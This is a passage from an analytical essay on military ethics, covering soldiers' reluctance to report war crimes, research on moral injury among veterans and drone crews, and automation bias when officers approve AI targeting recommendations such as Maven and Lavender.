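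Refusal can be much more common than it was among the Amsterdam students. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, ordered participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, and only 30% obeyed to the end. One likely reason is that the victim was taking part in the same session, whereas any harm to the Amsterdam students' friends would come later. The Amsterdam study found no personality differences between students who complied and those who refused or reported, but only 35 students refused or reported, so it could have missed anything short of a large difference.

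The 9% figure does not apply to soldiers. They have more to lose by reporting, but they also have a duty to do it, and the offences are graver. The doubt about predictions does apply, because soldiers' stated willingness to report, which rose after the Iraq course, is a prediction like those of the 138 students.

### Confidence and other people's expectations

Hilverda, van Gils and de Graaff (2018), in *Confronting Co-workers*, studied what explains people's intentions to confront colleagues about misconduct. They surveyed 374 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, just over half of them military, and asked how inclined they were to confront a colleague who behaved badly in the coming month, such as by bullying, harassment, discrimination or fraud.

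Confidence in being able to speak up, which psychologists call perceived behavioural control, was by far the strongest predictor of intention to do so, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. This means that a respondent who was one standard deviation more confident than an otherwise similar respondent would score 0.63 standard deviations higher on intention. Believing that others expected one to speak up had a weaker association with intention (0.14). The example that others set and the respondent's own attitude to speaking up had no significant association (0.07 each).

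Role models may matter to soldiers, but the survey by Hilverda and colleagues doesn't settle the question. When they analysed the military respondents separately, other people's example predicted intention and other people's expectations did not. Among civilians it was the other way round, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.

The result for attitudes is also weak. The questionnaire originally covered three bad consequences of speaking up, such as the colleague thinking badly of the person who did it. The researchers dropped these questions because the answers did not fit with those about the good consequences. The remaining measure covered only the benefits, so the survey can't show whether fear keeps people quiet.

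Even the result for confidence may partly reflect a wish to look good, because people who like to think of themselves as brave will say both that they could confront a colleague and that they would. Respondents rated their own inclination to speak up at 5.3 out of 7 and how often the people around them did so at 3.7. The two scales differ, but the Amsterdam students also expected more of themselves than of others.

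If confidence does matter, soldiers need practice in objecting more than they need further arguments for it. Hilverda and colleagues cite an experiment in which Norwegian cadets were given a lawful, low-stakes order to jump into cold seawater during training. About 76% jumped when nobody objected, but only 51% did after one cadet suggested not jumping. The Norwegian cadets who silently held their fire at the camp might have influenced others in a similar way if they had shouted.

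In September 2003 Baha Mousa, an Iraqi, died in British custody in Basra after soldiers had assaulted him and other detainees. A public inquiry found that people who could have intervened did not, and that the army's doctrine and procedures for handling prisoners were inadequate at the time. Silence among comrades was therefore only part of the failure.

Some police departments and armed forces run peer-intervention courses, in which people rehearse interrupting a colleague who is about to do something wrong. The Dutch and Norwegian results support this approach indirectly. It is hard to test directly because a successful interruption prevents the violation and usually leaves no record. Evaluators would have to count violations rather than interruptions, and compare squads with and without the course.

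None of the main studies of willingness to speak up can show that an ethics course makes soldiers more likely to report violations. The Iraq evaluation measured what soldiers said they would do. The Dutch survey also measured intentions, and it did not test a course. The Amsterdam experiment counted actual reports, but its participants were untrained students.

### Silence in the Australian special forces

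The Australian soldiers who kept quiet about the killings in Afghanistan knew the law. The Defence Force had trained its members in it extensively, according to the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020). The inquiry linked 25 current or former members to the suspected crimes, which included 39 killings, but it did not prove them.

Most of the suspected killings involved the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), where a sergeant or corporal commanded each patrol. The inquiry described him as a "demigod" to new troopers, and he could make or break their careers. It also found credible information that some patrol commanders had ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". A soldier who obeyed could not report his commander without confessing to a killing.

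Officers had usually received more ethics education, but they were often too far from the raids to use it. Troop commanders, who each oversaw several patrols, generally watched from a distance, and soldiers seem to have deliberately kept some things from them. Whetham, whom the inquiry asked to explain why nobody had reported the killings, notes that almost only officers were taught to handle ambiguity. Other ranks were mainly briefed on cases with clear right and wrong answers. He does not think better teaching alone would have been enough.

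Soldiers also had reason to fear speaking up. One troop commander stopped his men from shooting at "spotters", people they suspected of watching them for the enemy. They branded him unworkable, and his superiors apparently gave him no support. Whetham notes that no incidents were reported on that deployment, although that proves little in a unit that hid its incidents. Insiders told the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets that a lone whistleblower would face "shaming, ostracising, scapegoating". Some people feared for their families' safety. Others, including lawyers, left.

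The story came out through Crompvoets. The head of special operations had commissioned her to study the command's culture, and soldiers passed on rumours of war crimes to her but said they had witnessed nothing themselves. He took her findings to the Chief of Army, who asked for an inquiry in March 2016. Almost all the suspected crimes dated from 2009 to 2013.

Afghans had complained much earlier. Village elders, the Red Cross and Afghanistan's human rights commission passed on allegations, but the officers who handled them routinely dismissed them as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation. Those sent to assess a complaint quickly tended to look for evidence against it. Ethics training concentrates on people who might report violations, but in this case the people who received the reports needed it at least as much.

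In a smaller case of the same kind, a New Zealand soldier punched a detainee in January 2011 as his unit was putting the man into a vehicle. Rumours of the assault spread through the unit, and a government inquiry later found that the force had done too little about them.

### When someone does report

A senior British special forces officer, known publicly only as N1466, told a public inquiry that he had raised concerns through the chain of command in early 2011 about unlawful killings by the SAS. He said that senior commanders failed to act and that the killings continued until at least 2013, according to Amu TV's *UK special forces commander tried to cover up concerns about SAS killings*. BBC's *SAS war crime evidence suppressed, inquiry hears* reports that his testimony comes from summaries of closed hearings, so the public can't yet see how it stood up to questioning.

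Another officer, a former chief of staff of the special forces, gave his explanation of why the military police heard nothing for years. He believed that an investigation might have disrupted operations and damaged morale, and that some of the evidence came from a rival regiment, according to Morning Star's *SAS troops accused of war crimes were not referred to military police*. The government set up the inquiry in December 2022, nearly twelve years after N1466 says he spoke up. The Afghanistan Analysts Network (2025) credits the inquiry to pressure from victims' lawyers, whistleblowers and journalists. The inquiry, which is not a court, can decide whether there is credible evidence of unlawful killing.

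The Australian inquiry proposed a separate channel for soldiers to report allegations outside the chain of command. Michael Shoebridge, a former defence official, objects in Open Forum's *Beyond the wire* that this accepts false reporting through the chain of command as normal, when commanders need truthful reports to do their job. He is right about that need, but N1466's account suggests that soldiers also need another way to report when their superiors are the obstacle. A separate channel would not be enough on its own, because the special forces obstructed investigations that Australian military police did open. In one very serious case, the police could not visit the scene or speak to the Afghan witnesses.

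Training could also reduce uncertainty about when to speak up. A 2012 study by Marcia Miceli and colleagues, summarised by the British Psychological Society, suggests that organisations concentrate on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and neglect what employees need before they report. Employees need to know how much evidence is enough, to expect that colleagues won't dismiss their concerns, and to believe that speaking up can change something. Whetham quotes Robillard, a former US Ranger who kept silent because he was waiting for a moment of unmistakable wrongdoing. Instructors could tell soldiers that they may report a suspicion and that establishing the facts is an investigator's job.

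Official helmet cameras would make an army less dependent on soldiers having the courage to report violations. The Australian inquiry thought they might do more than any other single measure to ensure that special forces used force lawfully. Soldiers' private cameras had already exposed at least one apparent war crime.

The inquiry persuaded people to talk partly by protecting them. Prosecutors could not use a witness's statements, or anything investigators found because of them, against that witness, although they could use them against others. As a result, some of those involved could not be prosecuted, but the inquiry thought it unlikely that witnesses would have talked otherwise. The team interviewed 423 people, and even with this protection, two interviews were often not enough to get the full story. Some witnesses used techniques the military had taught them for resisting interrogation.

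The inquiry also forbade anyone to publish witnesses' names, but that protection may not last through a criminal trial. In April 2026 police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, one of Australia's most decorated soldiers, who faces five charges of murder as a war crime (Opinio Juris, *Australia’s ‘Most Decorated’ Soldier Charged with Five War Crimes of Murder*, 2026). He has denied killing civilians (The Queenslander, *‘Didn’t bloody murder’*, 2026). Patrick reports in *SAS witnesses in Ben Roberts-Smith war crimes murder trial warned their names* that dozens of former SAS soldiers who may have to testify no longer have protected identities and must ask a judge for anonymity. Instructors who promise soldiers that the army will protect witnesses should also tell them that a trial may end their anonymity.

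## What predicts moral injury, and can preparation reduce it?

Private Tolland may never have to tell an investigator about the blow he failed to report or the cupboard he smashed, but he may think about both for years. The usual picture of war trauma doesn't fit him well, because he was in little danger in that house and is troubled by his own conduct rather than a memory of fear.

### From betrayal to violated beliefs

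Jonathan Shay developed the idea of moral injury in the 1990s from his work with American veterans of the Vietnam War. Many of them reminded him of Achilles in Homer's *Iliad*, whose commander, Agamemnon, betrays him. Shay saw an army as a moral construction that depends on a shared sense of "what's right". He argued that leaders did lasting damage when they violated that sense, for example by making capricious decisions or exposing soldiers to undue risk. He also thought that betrayal could trigger a "berserker state" of extreme violence, so in his account moral injury could cause misconduct as well as result from it.

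Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, date the field's change of direction to 2009, when the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues published the definition of moral injury that most researchers now use. It covers a person's own acts and failures to act, as well as wrongs he only witnesses or learns about. The focus moved from mainly a broken bond between leader and soldier to a conflict inside a person who cannot reconcile what happened with what he believes. Nearly 4,000 publications have cited the 2009 paper.

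Researchers have generally kept betrayal, the cause Shay described, as one of several kinds of event that can lead to moral injury. Tolland did something wrong himself (the cupboard), witnessed something wrong (the blow) and failed to act on it. If his sergeant had then told the squad to lie about the search, Tolland would have experienced betrayal too.

### Telling the event from the injury

Researchers call these events "potentially" morally injurious because most people who go through one do not develop serious symptoms. In a survey of 1,232 American combat veterans, health workers and first responders, 47.3% had been through at least one such event, but only 6.0% had symptoms severe enough to suggest a moral injury (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026, *The role of measurement in moral injury care*). That is about one in eight of those who reported an event.

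Counting events and calling the total "moral injury" exaggerates the problem. Most studies to date have used questionnaires about events, such as the Moral Injury Events Scale, though newer scales measure symptoms.

| Scale | What respondents rate | Range | Cut-off for probable moral injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Injury Events Scale | Nine statements about wrongs they committed or saw, and about betrayal | 9–54 | None, because it mainly covers events |
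| Moral Injury Outcome Scale | 14 statements about shame and loss of trust in the past month | 0–56 | 37 |
| Moral Injury and Distress Scale | 18 possible reactions in the past month to an event they describe | 0–72 | 27 |

The American survey used the third scale. Respondents first describe the event, which lets researchers check that it was a moral one. When Griffin and colleagues analysed the symptoms, they excluded 279 unclear or unsuitable answers, including "Personal goals that I did not achieve". Of the remaining 645 people, 74.7% had minimal symptoms, 20.2% moderate and 5.1% severe. The two most common symptoms in the moderate group were feeling guilty and thinking they should have been able to do more.

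Swedish veterans reported far less moral injury. Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues (2025), in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, surveyed 1,940 people who had served abroad in places such as Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Mali. Of these, 504 (26%) had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment, but only eight of the 504 (1.6%) passed the cut-off of 37 on the Moral Injury Outcome Scale. About one in five of those who completed the scale had at least mild symptoms.

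The gap between one in eight and one in 63 does not show that Swedes are much hardier than Americans. The Swedish cut-off was about two-thirds of the maximum score, while the American one was less than two-fifths. The Swedish cut-off came from an Australian sample, and Nilsson and colleagues advise caution in applying it elsewhere. Some of the Swedish veterans had served more than twenty years earlier but were describing the past month, and two-thirds of those invited did not take part. Swedish forces also screen people carefully before sending them abroad, and most of these veterans had seen little fighting.

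Clinicians have had no standard interview for checking such questionnaire results. In *Mapping moral injury*, de Goede, Boelen and colleagues (2026) published what they describe as the first such interview, for use with veterans. They have tested whether it is practical and acceptable, but they do not present it as a diagnostic tool.

### How moral injury differs from PTSD

PTSD is a diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Typical symptoms include flashbacks, nightmares and an exaggerated startle response. Moral injury is not a diagnosis, and it centres on guilt and shame rather than fear.

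The difference matters in treatment. Some therapies for PTSD help patients correct mistaken beliefs, such as a survivor's belief that he caused an ambush. Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, point out that this may not suit a person whose self-blame is accurate, as Tolland's is when he blames himself for wrecking the cupboard.

In practice, PTSD and moral injury overlap heavily. Among the Swedish veterans, scores for the two had a correlation of 0.71, so about half of the variation in one went along with variation in the other. In the American survey, three of the 33 people with severe moral injury scored in the normal range for both PTSD and depression, so a clinic that screened only for those two conditions would have identified 30 of the 33.

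Warzone events are easier to separate into types than the symptoms that follow them. In *Development and Validation of a Brief Warzone Stressor Exposure Index*, Anyan, Nordstrand and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 6,205 Norwegian veterans of Afghanistan. The veterans' experiences fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled personal threat, traumatic witnessing and moral injury. A soldier's tour can therefore be dangerous without being morally troubling, or the reverse.

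### Which events do the most harm

The Swedish data suggest that a moral violation does most harm when it happens in the middle of danger or horror.

| What the veteran had experienced | Number | Probable PTSD | Probable moral injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traumatic event only | 736 | 1.4% | None |
| A morally challenging event only | 125 | Not reported | None |
| Both, on different occasions | 288 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
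| Both in the same event | 78 | 18.2% | 5.2% |

The rise in PTSD is convincing because 14 people had it in one group and 15 in a much larger group. The evidence on moral injury is weaker because the last two rows compare four people with three. Nilsson and colleagues hypothesize that frightened people have no time for moral reflection, and later judge themselves by what they could have done with a clear head.

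Of the veterans who reported a morally challenging event, 39% said it involved something they had done or failed to do, and about 65% had seen someone else act wrongly or fail to act. Five of the 100 veterans who reported both reached the cut-off for moral injury, compared with three of the 381 others. None of the 62 who reported only their own act reached it. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern. One possible explanation for the difference is that joining in a group's wrongdoing, as Tolland did, is harder to live with than a private mistake.

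The German study *Burnout and moral injuries after foreign deployment among medical personnel* (Langner, Börke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 91 military medical staff before and after deployments to places such as Kosovo and Afghanistan. On the Moral Injury Events Scale, respondents also gave higher ratings to statements about other people's acts than to statements about their own. The averages were 2.9 and 1.9 on six-point items, both on the "disagree" side.

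In some of the most distressing cases, a rule or an order had prevented someone from helping. One Swedish veteran recalled being refused permission to fly a badly wounded civilian woman to the force's own hospital by helicopter. Ryu, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons*, interviewed 20 surgeons who had served close to the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The surgeons described having to transfer civilian patients elsewhere under medical rules of engagement, which set whom a military hospital may treat. According to *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel*, which draws on a 2018 survey of 2,941 people, two stressful deployment experiences predicted moral injury most strongly: feeling responsible for the death of an ally and being unable to respond to a threat. Childhood maltreatment and sexual trauma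 connected with military service also predicted it.

The evidence on whether killing harms soldiers psychologically is contradictory. Earlier research found that veterans who had killed had more PTSD, anger, alcohol abuse and relationship problems, even after researchers allowed for combat exposure. Anyan and colleagues cite recent studies in which killing enemy combatants was not harmful in itself and may have protected against PTSD. Both findings could be right if the harm depends on whom the soldier killed and whether he thinks the killing was justified. Ethics training might then help by making clear when killing is lawful, but none of these studies examined that.

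### Which people are most vulnerable

Most of these studies survey people only once, after the event, so they can't show whether a soldier's troubles began before or after deployment. The main exception, *Moral Injury and Pre-Deployment Personality Factors as Contributors to Psychiatric Symptomatology* (Levi-Belz and Zerach, 2023), followed 335 Israeli combatants. The researchers interviewed them 12 months before enlistment, tested their personalities six months after it, and asked about morally injurious events and symptoms a year later, when they had returned from deployment.

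Combatants who had psychiatric difficulties and painful life events before enlisting reported more morally injurious events. They may have behaved differently, been given harder assignments, or judged similar events more negatively. The study can't separate these explanations because it relied on the combatants' own reports.

The link between betrayal and symptoms was also stronger among combatants who had been more aggressive and less able to manage their emotions before they deployed. Impulsivity affected this link too, but the published summary is unclear about the direction and gives no effect sizes. Soldiers reported both betrayal and symptoms in the same final survey. Levi-Belz and Zerach recommend identifying vulnerable soldiers and preparing them for moral situations, but they did not test this.

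In the German study, researchers surveyed soldiers before and after a deployment but measured moral injury only afterward. Moral injury scores correlated with emotional exhaustion after the deployment (0.49) and slightly more strongly with exhaustion before it (0.54). Burnout did not change significantly between the two surveys. Events during the deployment can't have caused the earlier exhaustion. Either exhausted people are more likely to have, notice or remember such events, or some of the injuries date from previous deployments, since more than half of the group had been abroad before.

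### Leaders and support

If betrayal by a leader can injure soldiers, good leaders should be able to protect them. The evidence fits this idea but does not establish it. Swedish veterans who thought their reception at home had been poor averaged 13.2 on an 80-point PTSD scale, compared with 5.4 for the rest. But veterans who are suffering have more reason to remember their reception as poor, and the scale measures PTSD symptoms, not moral injury.

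Williamson and colleagues recommend that leaders check on their teams regularly, talk openly about mistakes and protect people who report wrongdoing. One study they cite, on leaders who listen to and include their staff, examined bullying in the hospitality industry. Its results may well apply to a platoon, but soldiers, unlike hospitality workers, depend on one another for their lives.

Their warning about organisations that claim to have learned from an event and then change nothing applies to ethics training. A course may persuade a soldier to report a beating. If his commander then ignores the report, as N1466 says happened with British special forces, the soldier has both witnessed a wrong and been betrayed. Armies that teach people to report wrongs but don't act on the reports could be adding to the number of morally injurious events.

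Soldiers may also need someone to talk to outside the chain of command. *Preserving the human character in an inhuman situation* (Grimell, 2025) surveyed 50 Swedish military chaplains, who teach ethics and talk with soldiers under a duty of absolute secrecy. The survey gathered the chaplains' own views of what their work contributes and did not measure whether those soldiers fare better.

### Is the damage to beliefs or to relationships?

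Acampora and colleagues, who are philosophers and a scholar of religion, argue that the standard account of moral injury rests on untestable assumptions, namely that people hold fairly fixed moral beliefs and that a single serious event can damage them. They object that people see their moral beliefs violated every day without being injured, and that no one has shown how an event could traumatise a belief. Some veterans attribute their injuries to racism, sexism or the waste of public money rather than to any particular event. Tyler Boudreau, a former Marine, blamed his long experience of dealing with Iraqi civilians as an occupier.

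Acampora and colleagues propose that researchers look instead at damage to relationships and to a person's ability to take part in them. Their example is respect, which has little meaning until somebody shows it to a particular elder, patient or enemy. Losing the ability to give or expect respect is more than a change of opinion about it. They note that leading treatments already try to repair relationships.

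The proposal explains why betrayal and poor support appear so often in the research, and it returns to what Shay thought most important. It also fits Boudreau's case better than looking for his worst day would. It does less to explain why one member of a squad suffers and another, with the same sergeant and friends, does not. In the Swedish data, shame predicted PTSD symptoms much more strongly than loss of trust did (standardised coefficients of 0.60 and 0.17). That seems to favour the idea that the injury is to how a person sees himself, although shame is partly about what others would think. Acampora and colleagues present no new data and say that clinical researchers would have to develop and test their alternative.

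If they are right, a course that strengthens each soldier's values would miss much of the problem. An army would do more by training whole units with their leaders and by examining how it treats people who come forward.

### Does ethical preparation protect people?

No published trial appears to have assigned soldiers to ethics training and then measured moral injury. Williamson and colleagues describe research on prevention as still in its infancy. The evaluation of the Iraq course was done before today's scales existed; the Moral Injury Events Scale appeared in 2013. The available evidence doesn't show whether preparation helps, makes no difference or causes distress.

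Ethics training could reduce moral injury by improving conduct. Soldiers who do not abuse civilians have less to regret, and if a whole unit behaves better, its members also witness less abuse. After the Iraq course, fewer soldiers admitted damaging property and fewer had seen comrades mistreat someone. If those changes were real, the course probably prevented some morally injurious events.

Preparation might also help people live with events that nobody could prevent. Williamson and colleagues report that feeling unprepared for one's role is a risk factor for moral injury. They recommend that senior people lead frank discussions of what may happen and how it may feel. But someone in distress may look back and feel they were unprepared for an event that no course would have made bearable.

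Peter Lee, who studies military ethics at the University of Portsmouth, believes that ethics training "at least partially helps to protect against moral injury". In a recording by the university, he describes a drone crew with legal authority to kill a Taliban fighter who was laying a roadside bomb. It was freezing, night was falling and the man had his young son with him. The crew held fire because the boy would probably have died of exposure without his father. The example shows how ethics training can add to legal training, but not that the crew escaped moral injury. If the bomb had later killed an allied soldier, they might have felt responsible, and feeling responsible for an ally's death was one of the strongest predictors of moral injury in the Canadian survey.

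The best direct evidence on prevention comes from outside the armed forces, and it is discouraging. Williamson and colleagues cite research on workplace training that taught theories of ethical decision-making and let staff discuss dilemmas they had met. The training did not significantly reduce participants' moral distress compared with no training. It might still prevent moral injury, which is more severe and longer lasting than moral distress, but there is no evidence that it does. One review found that teaching people about trauma improved their knowledge and attitudes, but the review did not support its routine use on its own to prevent mental health problems. Researchers have begun to study virtual-reality simulations of ethically difficult situations but do not yet have clear results.

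Ethics training could also make distress worse. A soldier who has learned to notice moral problems will notice more of them, including some he can do nothing about, and Thompson and Jetly warned that this might leave some people more vulnerable at first. Ethics courses also try to encourage concern for the welfare of all people. Langner and colleagues cite earlier German research in which soldiers who held this value, called universalism, were more likely to develop PTSD, while those who valued power or pleasure were less likely to.

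The German medical study offers little support for this worry. Langner and colleagues tested 80 correlations between ten values and four measures of burnout at two points in time. Six were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four. Concern for all people was associated with one sign of burnout before deployment but not after it.

Some distress is useful because it may prompt a soldier to apologise, report what he saw or stop a comrade the next time. Training should therefore aim to keep ordinary guilt from becoming chronic and disabling, not to produce soldiers whom nothing troubles. A trial would have to measure symptoms and daily functioning as well as events, because trained soldiers might report more events simply by recognising more wrongs.

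Such a trial would also have to be large. If 6% of soldiers with the usual training developed probable moral injury and a better course cut that to 4%, researchers would need about 1,900 soldiers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole companies, rather than individual soldiers, to each course. This may be why researchers recommend such training more often than they test it. The therapy study *Traumatized German soldiers with moral injury* recommends value-based prevention before deployment, citing results from treating soldiers who were already ill.

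### Drone crews

Drone crews are the closest group to AI operators that researchers have studied in any number. Between 2016 and 2018, Lee observed two Royal Air Force squadrons and carried out 90 interviews with people who worked on their Reaper drones. He found that crews took war seriously, though some early critics had expected people who could kill from thousands of miles away to treat it like a video game. In *The Distance Paradox*, he argues that crews have never been physically farther from their targets, yet their cameras bring them about as close, visually, as First World War pilots were to the aircraft they shot down. A Reaper crew may watch one man for weeks, whereas a bomber crew over Cologne in 1942 could not make out individuals.

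The crews also watch things that they can't stop. One sensor operator told Lee that he had helped run a three-day school trip, and eighteen hours after coming home he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded. Interviews like this show what troubles people, but not how many are troubled or how badly.

The survey figures are mostly for PTSD. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) reports moderate to severe symptoms in 4.3% of US Air Force drone operators in one study, against 10–18% of troops returning from deployment and less than 1% of drone operators in military records. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months. They also state that operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, but the figures they quote are lower. Their review suggests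 that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, though they call part of this evidence preliminary.

We can't infer how common moral injury is from PTSD rates, because crews who are never in danger may feel guilt but show few signs of fear. Combat also isn't their only source of strain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress* describes a survey of more than 800 American crew members between 2009 and 2011. Nearly half reported high stress, which they linked more often to long, erratic schedules than to what they saw.

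The most direct data on moral injury come from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), in which US Air Force psychologists analysed answers from about 370 people who operate remotely piloted aircraft. They compared 16 kinds of remote combat experience with scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale. Experiences that involved non-combatants or made the person feel responsible were most strongly linked to those scores, especially on questions about witnessing wrongs. Overall, what people had experienced mattered about twice as much as the support they had from leaders and comrades. Support from leaders was linked mainly to lower scores for betrayal.

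Support might also have softened the effect of bad experiences, but that result was weak. Across 128 analyses, such an effect appeared two to three times as often as chance would produce. Support seemed to help in some of these cases, but the pattern was more complicated in others. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that the people worst affected may already have left the service.

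The main finding is also partly circular. The Moral Injury Events Scale covers morally troubling things that people have seen, so those who have seen civilians harmed will tend to score higher whether or not they are morally injured. Colon Rivera and colleagues recommend training crews before deployment for the moral problems they will face. Their data support covering these problems, especially harm to non-combatants, but they did not test any training.

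### AI operators

There is conjecture about moral injury among AI operators but almost no data. No published study appears to have measured it in people who approve or reject the recommendations of an AI decision-support system. In September 2026 some US Army chaplains in Europe attended a conference on the subject, where one concern was that automated systems would leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of their actions. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) reports the views of Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University. Kirkpatrick uses the phrase "paradox of distance" for much the same thing Lee found. He adds that moral injury might arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control", when a person answers for a decision that the software has in effect already made. He told Campbell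 that whether AI increases moral injury remains an open question.

The idea has some indirect support. In the Canadian survey, feeling responsible for a death and being unable to act were the two strongest predictors among deployment experiences, and an operator with nominal control could feel both about the same strike. The American drone data also suggest that responsibility matters. But the Canadian respondents described an ally's death or a threat to themselves, and neither survey covered AI.

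An operator who approves a wrong target could instead blame the software, much as Tolland could blame his sergeant, and feel very little. The software may also remove the closeness that troubles drone crews, who can watch a man for weeks and see him buy milk and play with his children. Someone approving a list of recommended targets may see only a location and a score. In that case a low rate of moral injury would not be reassuring, because operators who feel no responsibility for a recommendation have less reason to check it.

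The distress might also come later, when an investigation shows who was in the building. An operator who then learns that she approved the strike in a few seconds may judge herself as if she had had time to think. If she also learns that her commanders knew how often the system was wrong and did not tell her, she has suffered the kind of betrayal Shay described. Ethics training would not protect her from that, but telling her the system's true error rate beforehand might.

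Researchers could test Kirkpatrick's hypothesis more easily than most claims about moral injury, because the software records how long each operator had to decide, how often they could refuse, and how often they did. Researchers would need to compare operators who have enough time and authority to refuse with operators who do not, and track both groups' symptoms at least until after they learn what their decisions did.

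## Why do people approve a wrong AI recommendation?

An operator can approve an attack on the wrong building while knowing the law, wanting to follow it and feeling no anger towards anyone. Private Tolland was standing in the family's house when he smashed the cupboard, whereas an operator usually sees a name or a location on a screen, with a recommendation assembled from other people's work.

### One decision, step by step

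Suppose an officer, Captain Holt, is reviewing targets at a headquarters in the first days of a war. One is a warehouse that an analyst correctly recorded as a rocket store six years ago. The enemy has since moved the rockets and sold the building to a flour merchant, but nobody has updated the database.

The software combines the six-year-old entry with recent satellite images of lorries at the loading doors. Lorries would also visit a working rocket store, so the warehouse scores 94, near the top of the list. The score measures how closely the site resembles earlier targets, and much of it comes from the old entry, but Holt takes it to mean a 94% chance that the building is a military target.

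Holt opens the file and finds that the entry, the images and the score agree, as expected, because the software calculated the score from the entry and the images. To test the recommendation, she would need information the software had not used, such as a local business directory. Finding and comparing it would take 40 minutes. She has 200 sites to review in a ten-hour shift, or three minutes for each, so she marks the warehouse as reviewed.

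A military lawyer then correctly applies the law to the facts in the file, which describes the building as a rocket store. The commander sees that Holt and the lawyer have cleared the target and approves it. He assumes that Holt verified the building, but Holt assumed that the intelligence agency had done so and that the commander would stop anything doubtful.

Extra reviewers add little protection if each one relies on the last. If Holt and the commander each caught 80% of errors independently, 4% would get past both. If the commander trusted Holt's mark without checking, 20% would.

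### Following wrong advice and missing what the software did not flag

Holt approved the warehouse by following wrong advice, a form of automation bias that psychologists call an error of commission. The other form is an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. If a real rocket store had a clinic behind it and the screen showed no warning, Holt might not have looked for the clinic.

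In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave participants in a simulated flight task a mostly reliable automated aid. The participants missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. The participants were students, so the experiment doesn't show how common these errors are among trained officers.

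Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. In targeting, an operator who distrusts the software might spare the flour warehouse by accident, but might also dismiss a correct warning that a building is a clinic. The same officer may make both mistakes if she accepts the software's output when it fits what she expects and distrusts it when it doesn't.

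### Speed, volume and the habit of agreeing

Holt has 600 minutes for checking in a shift. A proper check takes 40 minutes, so she could properly check 15 of her 200 sites. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the list contains ten errors, and 15 sites chosen at random would include fewer than one of them on average. Telling her to be more careful would not change that. She would need fewer targets, more colleagues, or a way to pick out the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

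A system's good record makes its mistakes easier to miss. If 19 recommendations in 20 are right, Holt will usually find no error when she checks, and she will stop expecting one. Headquarters can also make approval the easier choice by counting targets approved per day, or by asking for a written explanation only when an officer rejects one. Exhaustion and obedience affect people at desks too, as they did the Norwegian cadets.

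The main American system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, ranks targets and suggests which unit and weapon to use. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage. In February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, US officials said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped to identify targets in particular strikes, according to Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm.

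In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used Maven on a far larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the American and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had longer than that for each target, because many people worked at once and had prepared some of the list years earlier, but no public figures show how much longer. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*).

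### How long did Lavender's reviewers have?

The best-known dispute over review time concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to be militants and, early in the war, listed as many as 37,000 men as suspects. By their account, after a sample check found the system right about 90% of the time, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. They said reviewers mainly confirmed that the target was male, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

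The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine every target independently.

Both statements about review could be true, since an army can require an independent examination that its officers skip when they are busy. Records of how long each review lasted could settle whether that happened, but none are public. The officers' account is more credible because they did the work and describe their own conduct unfavourably, but six people can't establish what was normal across the military.

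What reviewers check matters as much as how long they spend. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, it wrongly included about 3,700 people, and confirming that targets were male would have caught only the women among them. If the officers' account is right, commanders chose a short check even though the number of names didn't rule out a longer one. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names in a little over two weeks.

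### The Vincennes: the crew misread correct data

People also make fatal targeting errors when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards the ship.

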